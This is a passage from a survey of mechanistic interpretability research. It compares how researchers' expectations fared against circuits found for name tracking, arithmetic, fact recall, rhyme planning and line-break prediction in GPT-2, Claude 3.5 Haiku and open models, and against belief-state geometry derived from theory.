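One name mover is central to both of GPT-2's groups but receives different information in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly". This can't work when the correct name comes first, and the name mover then relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test of whether their description fitted. The finding that the signals differ between the groups does not depend on the descriptions.

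Franco and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a multilingual model. The model used the same components for the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language.

But two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that only required copying an earlier sequence, and varied how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each set of connections also helped with the other tokens. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They argue that researchers should test each circuit on every condition before concluding that a model uses different mechanisms. Their study did not examine signals inside a component, where Franco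 and colleagues found the clearest difference, so the two results are compatible.

The later work retains the heads that Wang and colleagues found but casts doubt on whether the model uses one procedure for every sentence. The sentence-by-sentence result is a partial match for the expectation reconstructed from the original circuit.

### Later years in a sentence

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two digits above 32 are a valid ending. On average, the model gave valid years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

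The researchers used path patching to identify seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers. The heads attend to "32" and carry it to the end of the sentence. The first of these MLP layers mainly feeds the others. The next two raise the scores of the years after 32, and the last favours roughly the first 50 of those years, perhaps because few wars last longer.

To test the circuit, the researchers fed information from a sentence whose first year was 1701 to the rest of the model. The model kept 89.5% of its original margin between valid and invalid years. When they fed that information only to the circuit, the model favoured invalid years by 36.6 points.

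The comparison depends on several neurons together. Each one makes some years more likely and others less likely in a fixed pattern, and the start year changes only the strength of that pattern, so a single neuron can't move the cutoff from 32 to 57. But the combined output of the ten most important neurons in one layer roughly gives the right cutoff for every start year.

The researchers also found that the model arranges the years in numerical order along a curve. Removing the directions that contain this curve hardly affected performance, although the curve had looked like a natural basis for comparing years. They could not say how the MLP layers make the comparison, and pointed out that the layers might have memorised which years come after which.

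The circuit also activates when it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small still predicts years after 32, using the same components.

Hanna and colleagues don't say what they expected. A specialist would probably have guessed that attention heads fetch the start year and MLP layers compare it with the candidate end years, since only attention can move information between positions. It would have been harder to foresee that the comparison is spread over many neurons and that the ordered curve apparently doesn't matter. The circuit partly matches this reconstructed expectation.

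The interpretability company Goodfire later studied the same task with a different method in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. It used cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate a model's MLP layers with many features, few of which are active at once. The researchers trained them on GPT-2 small and looked for the features that most influenced the answer to "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

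Many of these features did favour larger numbers. Some were much narrower than the neurons Hanna and colleagues described, including one that affected the answer only when the start year was 11. Others depended surprisingly little on the start year. Some features had no obvious use in the task. One promoted even numbers after odd ones and also responded just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", and another promoted multiples of five. The researchers compared some of these features to those Anthropic found for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

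The replication partly matches the expectation set by the earlier circuit. Its evidence is weaker than the original evidence because Goodfire selected the features from a single sentence, picked the clearest ones by hand, and reported no experiments that removed them. For several features, the text that activated them most strongly did not fit their measured effect on the answer.

### Adding with waves

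The textbook method for addition is to add the digits from right to left and carry. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported a different method in GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, which the researchers had trained further on addition problems. The model answered 99.7% of new problems correctly.

One problem was "Put together 15 and 93", with the answer 108. Some components raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all numbers with the right remainder, such as every even number. Each component's scores were roughly a sum of a few waves, so the final score of a candidate $n$ was approximately

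$$\mathrm{logit}(n)\approx\sum_T A_T\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,(n-108)}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps before a wave repeats and $A_T$ is its strength. The wave with $T=2$ favours even numbers. The one with $T=5$ favours 103, 108 and 113, and the one with $T=10$ favours 98, 108 and 118. Much longer waves favour the region around 108. They don't have to peak at exactly the right place, because the short waves settle which number in that region is correct.

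Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either the long or the short waves. The model's accuracy fell to the following levels:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes fitted the explanation. Without long waves in the MLP layers, it was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it was wrong by less than 6.

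The waves come from pretraining on ordinary text. When the same network was trained only on addition, starting from random weights, it did not develop the short waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, with many answers off by one. The smallest GPT-2 reached 54% when trained this way, but 100% when given the number embeddings of a pretrained model.

This partly matches what specialists would probably have expected. They knew that networks can use waves for modular addition, but ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, and nobody seems to have predicted that a model would combine a rough estimate with several remainders. In hindsight, waves that repeat every ten numbers make sense for numbers written in base 10.

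### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three larger models that had no extra training on addition: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They asked them to add numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that the models represent a number $a$ as

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top},$$

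with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a matrix $C$ fitted to the model's activations. The first term grows steadily with the number, and each pair of waves goes around a circle. A line and one circle together form a helix, like a spring.

To test this, the researchers took a prompt with a different first number and patched in the activations their formula gave for the original number. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. For some other tasks, such as division by 5, the helix did worse than a generic summary of the activations, so the models probably don't represent numbers only as a helix.

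Kantamneni and Tegmark based their hypothesis about how GPT-J adds on the Clock algorithm for modular addition. Attention heads carry the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the end of the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 convert this into an answer. Patching supports each stage, but the researchers could not isolate the step in which the model combines the two helices. They suspect the model uses the Clock's trigonometric identities. The Pizza algorithm is a reason for caution, because it also starts and ends with numbers on circles but combines them differently.

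### A collection of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They asked whether GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models used a proper algorithm to add, subtract, multiply and divide or had memorised the answers, and concluded that the models did neither.

The researchers first found a circuit that accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on arithmetic, measured by the right answer's logit. The circuit needed only about 200 neurons in each of the model's middle and late MLP layers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern and promote answers that fit it. For "226 − 68", one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and 158 gets the highest score because many of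 them each raise its score a little.

The researchers used an automatic procedure to sort 91% of the most important neurons into such types. They identified the types by looking at the neurons' activations, and assigned a neuron to a type if its strongest responses overlapped enough with that type's pattern. A neuron could therefore fit its type and still respond to many other things.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that reads the wave $\cos(2\pi(a+b-8)/10)$ and is active only when the wave is high will respond to sums that end in 7, 8 or 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading a circle with period 10, and Nikankin and colleagues as a heuristic for the last digit. A neuron that reads a wave with a longer period would look like a heuristic for a range of results. Nikankin and colleagues regard the Fourier features as part of a more complex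 mechanism.

The accounts disagree about the procedure. In the Clock account, several layers build a representation of the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. In the other account, many independent rules each add some support for the right answer, and the model uses no single method. Differences between models can't explain this disagreement, because both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Such differences may explain why Zhou and colleagues found attention so important for the last digit in GPT-2-XL, while both later teams found that MLP layers do most of the computation.

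How these models add is unresolved. A decisive test would have to show how the neurons obtain information about the sum, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Labelling a neuron by the sums it responds to doesn't explain that step either. The helix partly matches the expectation that can be reconstructed from earlier work, since Zhou and colleagues had already found its periodic components but not its linear one.

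### Recalling a fact

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan, Kramár and Shah (2023) tried to work out how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the lookup down to a group of early MLP layers, after which a linear probe could read the sport from the model's activations. They then tried to explain what the neurons in those layers do.

Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone is enough to identify basketball, so the layers have to combine the two names. The researchers falsified several simple hypotheses about how this happens, including the natural guess that individual neurons recognise a full name and write out the sport in a single step. How the lookup works remains unresolved.

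The task may help explain the failure. People can describe how to find the name that occurs only once or how to add two numbers, so researchers had an idea of which steps to look for. But nobody can work out from Michael Jordan's name that he played basketball, so there is no obvious human method to compare with the model's.

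## Tracing computations in production language models

When a task has no obvious human method, researchers need a way to find mechanisms that nobody has proposed. Anthropic developed such a method and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it had released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report findings on about ten kinds of behaviour and list the ones that surprised them. They made the list afterwards and acknowledge that they had not registered any hypotheses, so it shows at best what they later said they had expected.

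### How an attribution graph works

Because single neurons are often polysemantic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute for the MLP layers. It is a cross-layer transcoder, like the ones Goodfire later trained on GPT-2 small, and the version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If $a_{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, the substitute for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

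$$\hat{y}_\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell} W_{\ell'\to\ell}\,a_{\ell'}.$$

Training brings $\hat{y}_\ell$ close to the real output and penalises the use of many features. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely.

When the largest transcoder replaced the MLP layers of a smaller, 18-layer model, the model predicted the same next token as the original for only about 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, researchers add the remaining errors back in as unexplained terms and fix the attention weights at the values the original model used. These changes force the output to match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

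Fixing the attention weights also makes the connections between features simple. The total input to feature $t$ is

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $s$ runs over the earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Each term becomes an arrow in an attribution graph, which leads from the prompt to one output token. The researchers remove about nine-tenths of the graph's nodes, which costs about 20% of the behaviour explained, and group similar features by hand.

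The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed or strengthened groups of features in Claude and measured what changed. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects. Because they held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, effects before that layer had to match the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

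If the output changes as predicted, the features influence the behaviour in roughly the way the graph suggests. Like activation patching, the test can't rule out other mechanisms, and it covers only one prompt. Researchers also often change features by much more than they normally vary, such as setting one to ten times its usual activation with the sign reversed. The graph also doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. In a multiple-choice question, it can show that the model fetched information from option B, but not how the model determined that B was correct.

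Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, so the examples are a biased sample of Claude's mechanisms. Even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The method has trouble with obscure names, long chains of reasoning and prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. If the answer copies an earlier word, the graph shows only an arrow from that word to the output.

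### Planning a rhyme

In the best-known case, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers first hypothesised that the model improvises, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme until features for sound and meaning together determine the last word.

The researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through the model and found that much of the circuit was active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and these promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The features for the candidate endings seem to be the model's ordinary features for those words, not special ones for planning.

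To test this, the researchers changed features at the line break and measured how the model would complete "His hunger was like a starving":

| Change at the line break | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", add "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14% |
| Suppress the rhyme with "it" | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
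| Replace it with a rhyme with "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% |

The researchers also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at each of the other tokens, but only the intervention at the line break had an effect.

These tests concern the last word, and a model could store a rhyme in advance without using it to write the rest of the line. The researchers therefore suppressed "rabbit" and had the model continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. When they suppressed both candidates, added "green" and sampled the whole second line 500 times, 73% of the lines ended in "green". Many led up to it naturally, with phrases such as "so youthful and green".

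In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word made Claude end its line with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may lack some of these features, or Claude may not always plan. The 70% figure doesn't settle which, because it measures how often Claude writes towards an inserted word, not how often it plans one itself.

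Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states the original expectation more strongly, reporting that the team had set out to show that the model did not plan. One reader found this expectation shocking, because language models since GPT-2 had written rhymes that seemed impossible without looking at least a few words ahead. Researchers had also found plans in networks that play chess and Sokoban before then.

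A member of the team replied that they had not ruled out planning in general. They had several hypotheses, including an explanation they had not thought of. Planning did not look like the best hypothesis for poems until they saw the evidence. The team member added that mechanisms often surprise the researchers at first and then look obvious. In an earlier project, the team found features for the word "the" in particular contexts and at first suspected a bug.

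The team's expectation of improvisation seems less firm in the reply than in the announcement, but the team still did not expect planning. Earlier work on language models gave no clear guidance either, since one study had found no evidence of planning in small models and only tentative signs of looking ahead in larger ones. The poem case therefore counts as a mismatch with a stated expectation. The causal evidence is good for this couplet but weaker for poems in general.

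### Rhymes in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for similar planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study. They count a representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

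They began with the simple task of choosing between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model needs "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it produced the article. Removing such features made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them corrected many failures. The result matches the expectation reconstructed from the poem study, but the researchers were surprised that models which usually failed the task also had planning features.

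The results for couplets were different. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, but it seemed to write most of the second line with little planning. Features that detect an approaching line ending then caused it to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

When the researchers replaced that sound with another, the larger models used the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The replacement also changed the words before the rhyme. To check whether these words prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and had the model fill it in, still steering it towards the new sound. The model produced the new rhyme about as often from the original line as from the line written under steering. The couplets partly match what the results on Claude suggested, because they show evidence of forward planning but little evidence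 of backward planning.

Larger models may rely more on the line break to plan rhymes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to read rhyme information at different positions in a couplet. Within the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, only the largest model showed clear signs of planning at the line break. This fits the idea that planning emerges with size, though the evidence comes only from probes.

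In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran a more direct causal test on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Jacopin added a word's feature at the line break and let the model write the whole next line. In the main test on Gemma 2 2B, the intervention affected only the next token. The added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples but did not carry over to the rhyme at the end.

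Lindsey and colleagues had traced features back from a completed rhyme, but Jacopin had chosen them by the words they promote, which could miss the features that hold a plan. Jacopin therefore also replaced all of Gemma's activations at the line break with those from an almost identical poem whose previous line ended in a different sound. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The activations differed between the two poems, but this had no detectable effect on Gemma's rhymes.

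Jacopin treats this as limiting where the Claude result applies rather than refuting it, and suggests that planning at the line break may need a larger model. The case is unresolved because the experiments are evidence against one location for the plan but don't show how these models choose their rhymes.

The study also found that such experiments are sensitive to details the Claude paper gives little information about. The best steering strength varied 25-fold between tests, and in one test, choosing a different feature raised the largest effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times. Jacopin criticises Lindsey and colleagues for not reporting the steering strength used in their test of different positions, though their figures give one for most of the other poem experiments.

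Steering can also change how often a model rhymes without controlling which word it picks. Jacopin repeated an experiment from *What's the plan?* (2026) and found that the same method lowered Llama 3.2 3B's rhyme rate from 60% to 30% but could raise Gemma 2 2B's by 20 percentage points.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would first work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph contains both steps. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which work together with features for saying the name of a capital to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

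The researchers tested the middle step by replacing the Texas features with those for other places. California features changed the answer to "Sacramento" (97% probability), and Byzantine Empire features changed it to "Constantinople" (93%). However, the researchers had to inject the Byzantine features at eight times their normal strength, compared with twice for California. They suggest that places other than US states fit less naturally into this circuit.

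Lindsey and colleagues describe the two steps as intuitive, and earlier researchers had found evidence of similar steps in other models. The team did not foresee the separate features for saying a capital. They also point out that researchers looking only for the two-step route could have found it and missed the shortcut. The result partly matched a stated expectation. Hanna and Ameisen note that circuits for this kind of recall look similar in Gemma 2 2B, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Claude.

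Claude's handling of different languages was more predictable. The researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuits they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave an opposite of "hot" in the appropriate language each time. Researchers had already found similar shared representations in other models, so this result matches a reconstructed expectation.

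### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic mentions that Claude might have added numbers by memorising a large table of sums or by using the method taught in school. The graph for 36 + 59 shows neither method. One path estimates that the answer is near 92, another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5, and together they give 95.

The path for the last digit depends on features that work like entries in an addition table. One responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. A feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers and becomes active if the total is high enough. Write $f(x,y)$ for that total. Then

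$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, which means at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature will then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect a sum of 5 in a single step. A specialist could have worked this out before looking inside the model.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The tests therefore support the separation into two paths better than they support exact predictions of the answer when features are suppressed.

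The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes the overall structure of the addition circuit as surprising, along with the range of contexts in which the table entries were active. The case therefore counts as unmatched, judged by a stated expectation. If it were judged only by earlier literature, it would count as partly matched, because Nikankin and colleagues had already described rules for ranges and last digits in open models.

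### Declining to answer

When researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it could find no record of such a person. The graph suggests that features for being unable to answer are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, rather than being triggered by an unfamiliar name, as one might expect. If the question is about someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress those default features.

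Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a sport, such as chess. But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, although the graph implied it would. The interventions also had to be strong to have much effect, so the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

The same features may explain some false answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper that he did not write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer.

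Anthropic calls it counterintuitive that the model declines to answer by default. The result partly matched the researchers' stated expectations. They had expected features for famous people to suppress features for unfamiliar names, but they had not expected to find general features for knowing an answer.

### Counting characters

In October 2025, Anthropic published a study of how a language model predicts where each line will end when it continues text with a fixed line width. If the lines are 60 characters wide and the current one already has 55, an eight-letter word won't fit. People do this task by eye, but a language model receives tokens of different lengths and has to work out the number of characters from those.

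Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up token lengths and represents the total as a position along a curve in its activations. Different features cover different stretches of the curve. The researchers compare these features to place cells, brain cells that respond when an animal is in a particular location. Attention heads then "twist" such curves, which lets the model compare the current total with the line width.

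A specialist would have expected the model to count characters and compare the total with the width. The specialist might also have expected a curved encoding, since Kantamneni and Tegmark had found that language models represent numbers on a helix. It would have been much harder to predict that attention heads would make the comparison by twisting curves. The case partly matches this reconstructed expectation.

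Other researchers have looked for the same representation in open models. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) reproduced part of Anthropic's result, but some findings differed. Sinii and Balagansky's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) compared models from several families, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Pythia, and found that size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks.

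*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* trained a small transformer only to predict line breaks at one fixed width. The model became accurate when an ordered representation of the character count formed. Removing that representation had no effect early in training but hurt performance more and more as the representation developed. This matches the expectation set by the Claude study about what the network would represent and how, although this network did not have to infer the line width from earlier lines because the width never changed.

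## Algorithms derived from theory before the network was examined

Most of the researchers discussed so far examined a network and worked backwards from its behaviour. A few first worked out mathematically what a network trained on a certain task should contain, then examined one. This makes it easier to tell whether the prediction came before the finding. But the mathematics may explain much less about how the network works than a good match suggests.

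### Tracking a hidden state

The clearest example is the fractal that Shai and colleagues found. They trained a transformer on tokens from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between states that an observer can't see. Their process, Mess3, has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then has an 85% chance of emitting the token that belongs to its new state and a 7.5% chance of emitting each of the others.

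An ideal observer who knows these rules keeps a probability for each state and updates all three after every token. Let the row vector $\eta$ hold these probabilities, and let entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ be the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting token $x$. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. Starting with no information, the observer's beliefs change like this:

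| Tokens seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A, A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| B, A | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The last two rows contain the same tokens but give different beliefs, so it isn't enough to count tokens.

Three probabilities that sum to one define a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token applies one of three rules that squeeze the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and repeating these rules produces a fractal. Shai and colleagues chose Mess3 because a network would be unlikely to contain such an intricate shape by accident.

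The researchers ran the trained network on every possible input, calculated the correct belief for each, and fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to those beliefs. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so the map's estimates were typically off by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A linear map from 64 numbers might produce a desired shape from almost anything, so the researchers ran several controls. When they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, the error was about the same. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also missing early in training and became sharper as the network learned.

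Mess3 is a limited test because different beliefs about its state always imply different probabilities for the next token, so even a network that tracked only those probabilities would have to distinguish the beliefs. The researchers therefore also used a process that emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, and then starts again. An observer of this process can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Across all the network's layers, the distances between its representations of these states matched the distances between the beliefs well ($R^2 = 0.95$) and the distances between next-bit predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$), so the network had kept information that would only become useful for later predictions.

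In a post about the work, Shai and colleagues call the fractal an "a priori and specific theoretical prediction". No dated record shows that they made the prediction before examining the network, so it remains a stated expectation. But Marzen and Crutchfield described the Mess3 process in 2017, and its rules completely determine the fractal, so the team could not have adjusted the prediction to fit the network. The case remains a match on quantities and encoding.

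### What any good predictor must contain

The prediction rests on a 2001 result by Shalizi and Crutchfield, which implies that if a recurrent network predicts the next token as well as possible, its internal state must keep everything from the past that helps predict the entire future. Shai and colleagues hypothesized that the same is true of transformers. If so, a transformer that predicts Mess3 almost perfectly must contain the information in the belief state in some form. Finding that information confirms little more than that the network learned the task, so the interesting discovery was how the network represents it.

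The theory did not require the network to represent beliefs linearly. The researchers cite a transformer with hand-written weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without doing so. In the podcast interview *36*, Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers, a co-author, told Filan (2024) that they had no good explanation for the linearity. They also had not been looking for beliefs spread across several layers, though the theory could explain this afterwards. The last layer only has to predict the next bit, so the network can discard other distinctions by then.

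The theory also does not specify how the network arrives at its beliefs. The network read at most ten tokens, which allows only 59,049 full-length sequences. A network that had memorised a belief for each sequence would pass the regression test just as well as one that updated its beliefs step by step. Shai and colleagues did not test for an updating circuit or intervene on the directions they found.

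They suggest that the same theory explains why Othello-GPT represents the board, since the position determines which moves can follow. But given whose turn it is, a network can convert between "black and white" and "mine and theirs", so both labelings contain the same information. The theory could have predicted that the network would represent the board, but not how it would label the pieces.

### How attention approximates the updates

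*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer computes these beliefs. Bayesian updating processes the tokens in order, with each update depending on the last, but an attention layer has to add up contributions from all earlier positions at once.

After the MLP layer, the activations formed the expected fractal. Between the attention and MLP layers they formed a different one, which the researchers call "previously unexpected". They explained it by treating each token as if it were the only evidence. If $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$, attention calculates how each token alone would change the belief about $S_d$ and adds the changes:

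$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big].$$

For the tokens A, B in the table above, this gives 0.51, 0.63 and −0.14. These numbers sum to 1 but can't be probabilities, because the third is negative. The MLP layer then has to move them towards the correct values of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

The formula also predicts how quickly attention falls with distance. If the process moves to each of the other states with probability $x$, a token's influence is multiplied by $1-3x$ for every step back. When $x$ is more than a third, this factor is negative, so the influence alternates in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, which suggests the network needs two heads, one for each sign. In the experiments, networks with one head learned only an incomplete version of the beliefs, while networks with two heads learned the predicted solution.

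The researchers derived the full equations after noticing how attention decayed, so some of what the equations describe was not a prediction. The equations got the sign of the embeddings wrong at the first two positions, and they fitted less well when tokens revealed the state very clearly. The MLP's final step still lacks a full explanation. This case partly matched a stated expectation, because the researchers predicted the final beliefs but not the intermediate fractal.

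### Several hidden processes at once

The hidden state behind ordinary text could take so many values that no model could store a probability for each one. A model could save space by tracking different parts of the world separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data from five simple processes running side by side. Each combination of their outputs became one of 432 tokens, and nothing in the tokens showed that five processes were involved.

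A belief about one of these processes is a point in the triangle, so two numbers describe it. Tracking the five processes separately therefore takes 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination jointly takes $3^5-1=242$. If the processes are independent, both methods allow perfect prediction. The researchers point out that "possibility does not imply preference", so a network that could track the processes separately might still track them jointly.

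Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained network's activations, whereas tracking the five processes jointly would have needed 135. The subspaces for the processes were nearly at right angles to each other. Wider networks gave similar results, even though they were large enough to track the processes jointly.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still started with about 10 dimensions and only later used more to improve their predictions.

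This result matches a stated expectation about encoding. It is better evidence of how networks tend to encode information than the original fractal, because accurate prediction alone didn't favour either answer. *The geometry of nonergodic composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai) has since extended the approach to data drawn from a mixture of processes. It recovered a cone for each process from a transformer's activations, and each cone grew or shrank with the evidence for that process.

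### Beliefs in natural-looking text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a hidden process to more realistic data. While the language model Gemma 2 2B wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations at each token along one of eight unrelated directions. The hidden process moved around a ring of these directions, keeping the current one at each token with 95% probability and otherwise switching to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone.

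A linear probe recovered an ideal observer's beliefs about the current direction from the small transformer with an $R^2$ of 0.49. But it reached 0.41 on a control network whose training text jumped freely between the eight directions. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction, which requires no knowledge of the ring.

Jerpelea also averaged the network's activations for each of the eight states and found that the averages formed a ring in the right order. The ring could have been an illusion, because activations just after a switch still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this alone pulls neighbouring averages together. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only the text before the first switch. The ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation, but a circular pattern still explained 38% of the variance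 between the averages. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while in the control networks it ranked near the middle. The result partly matched a stated expectation, because the network did arrange the states in a ring, but not as its main arrangement.

Testing a pretrained model is harder on text whose hidden variables are unknown. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of features whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape could represent a belief, but it could also appear when separate features cover different contexts. Levinson therefore tested whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group.

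Five of 13 candidate groups passed, and none of three random groups did. One of the five seemed to distinguish first, second and third person, and steering its activations also changed the text as intended. But the group's advantage in prediction held only near the corners of the shape, not in the middle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Its steering score of 0.419 was also not far above the best random group's 0.358. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and whether Gemma represents beliefs this way is unresolved.

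### Gradient descent inside a prompt

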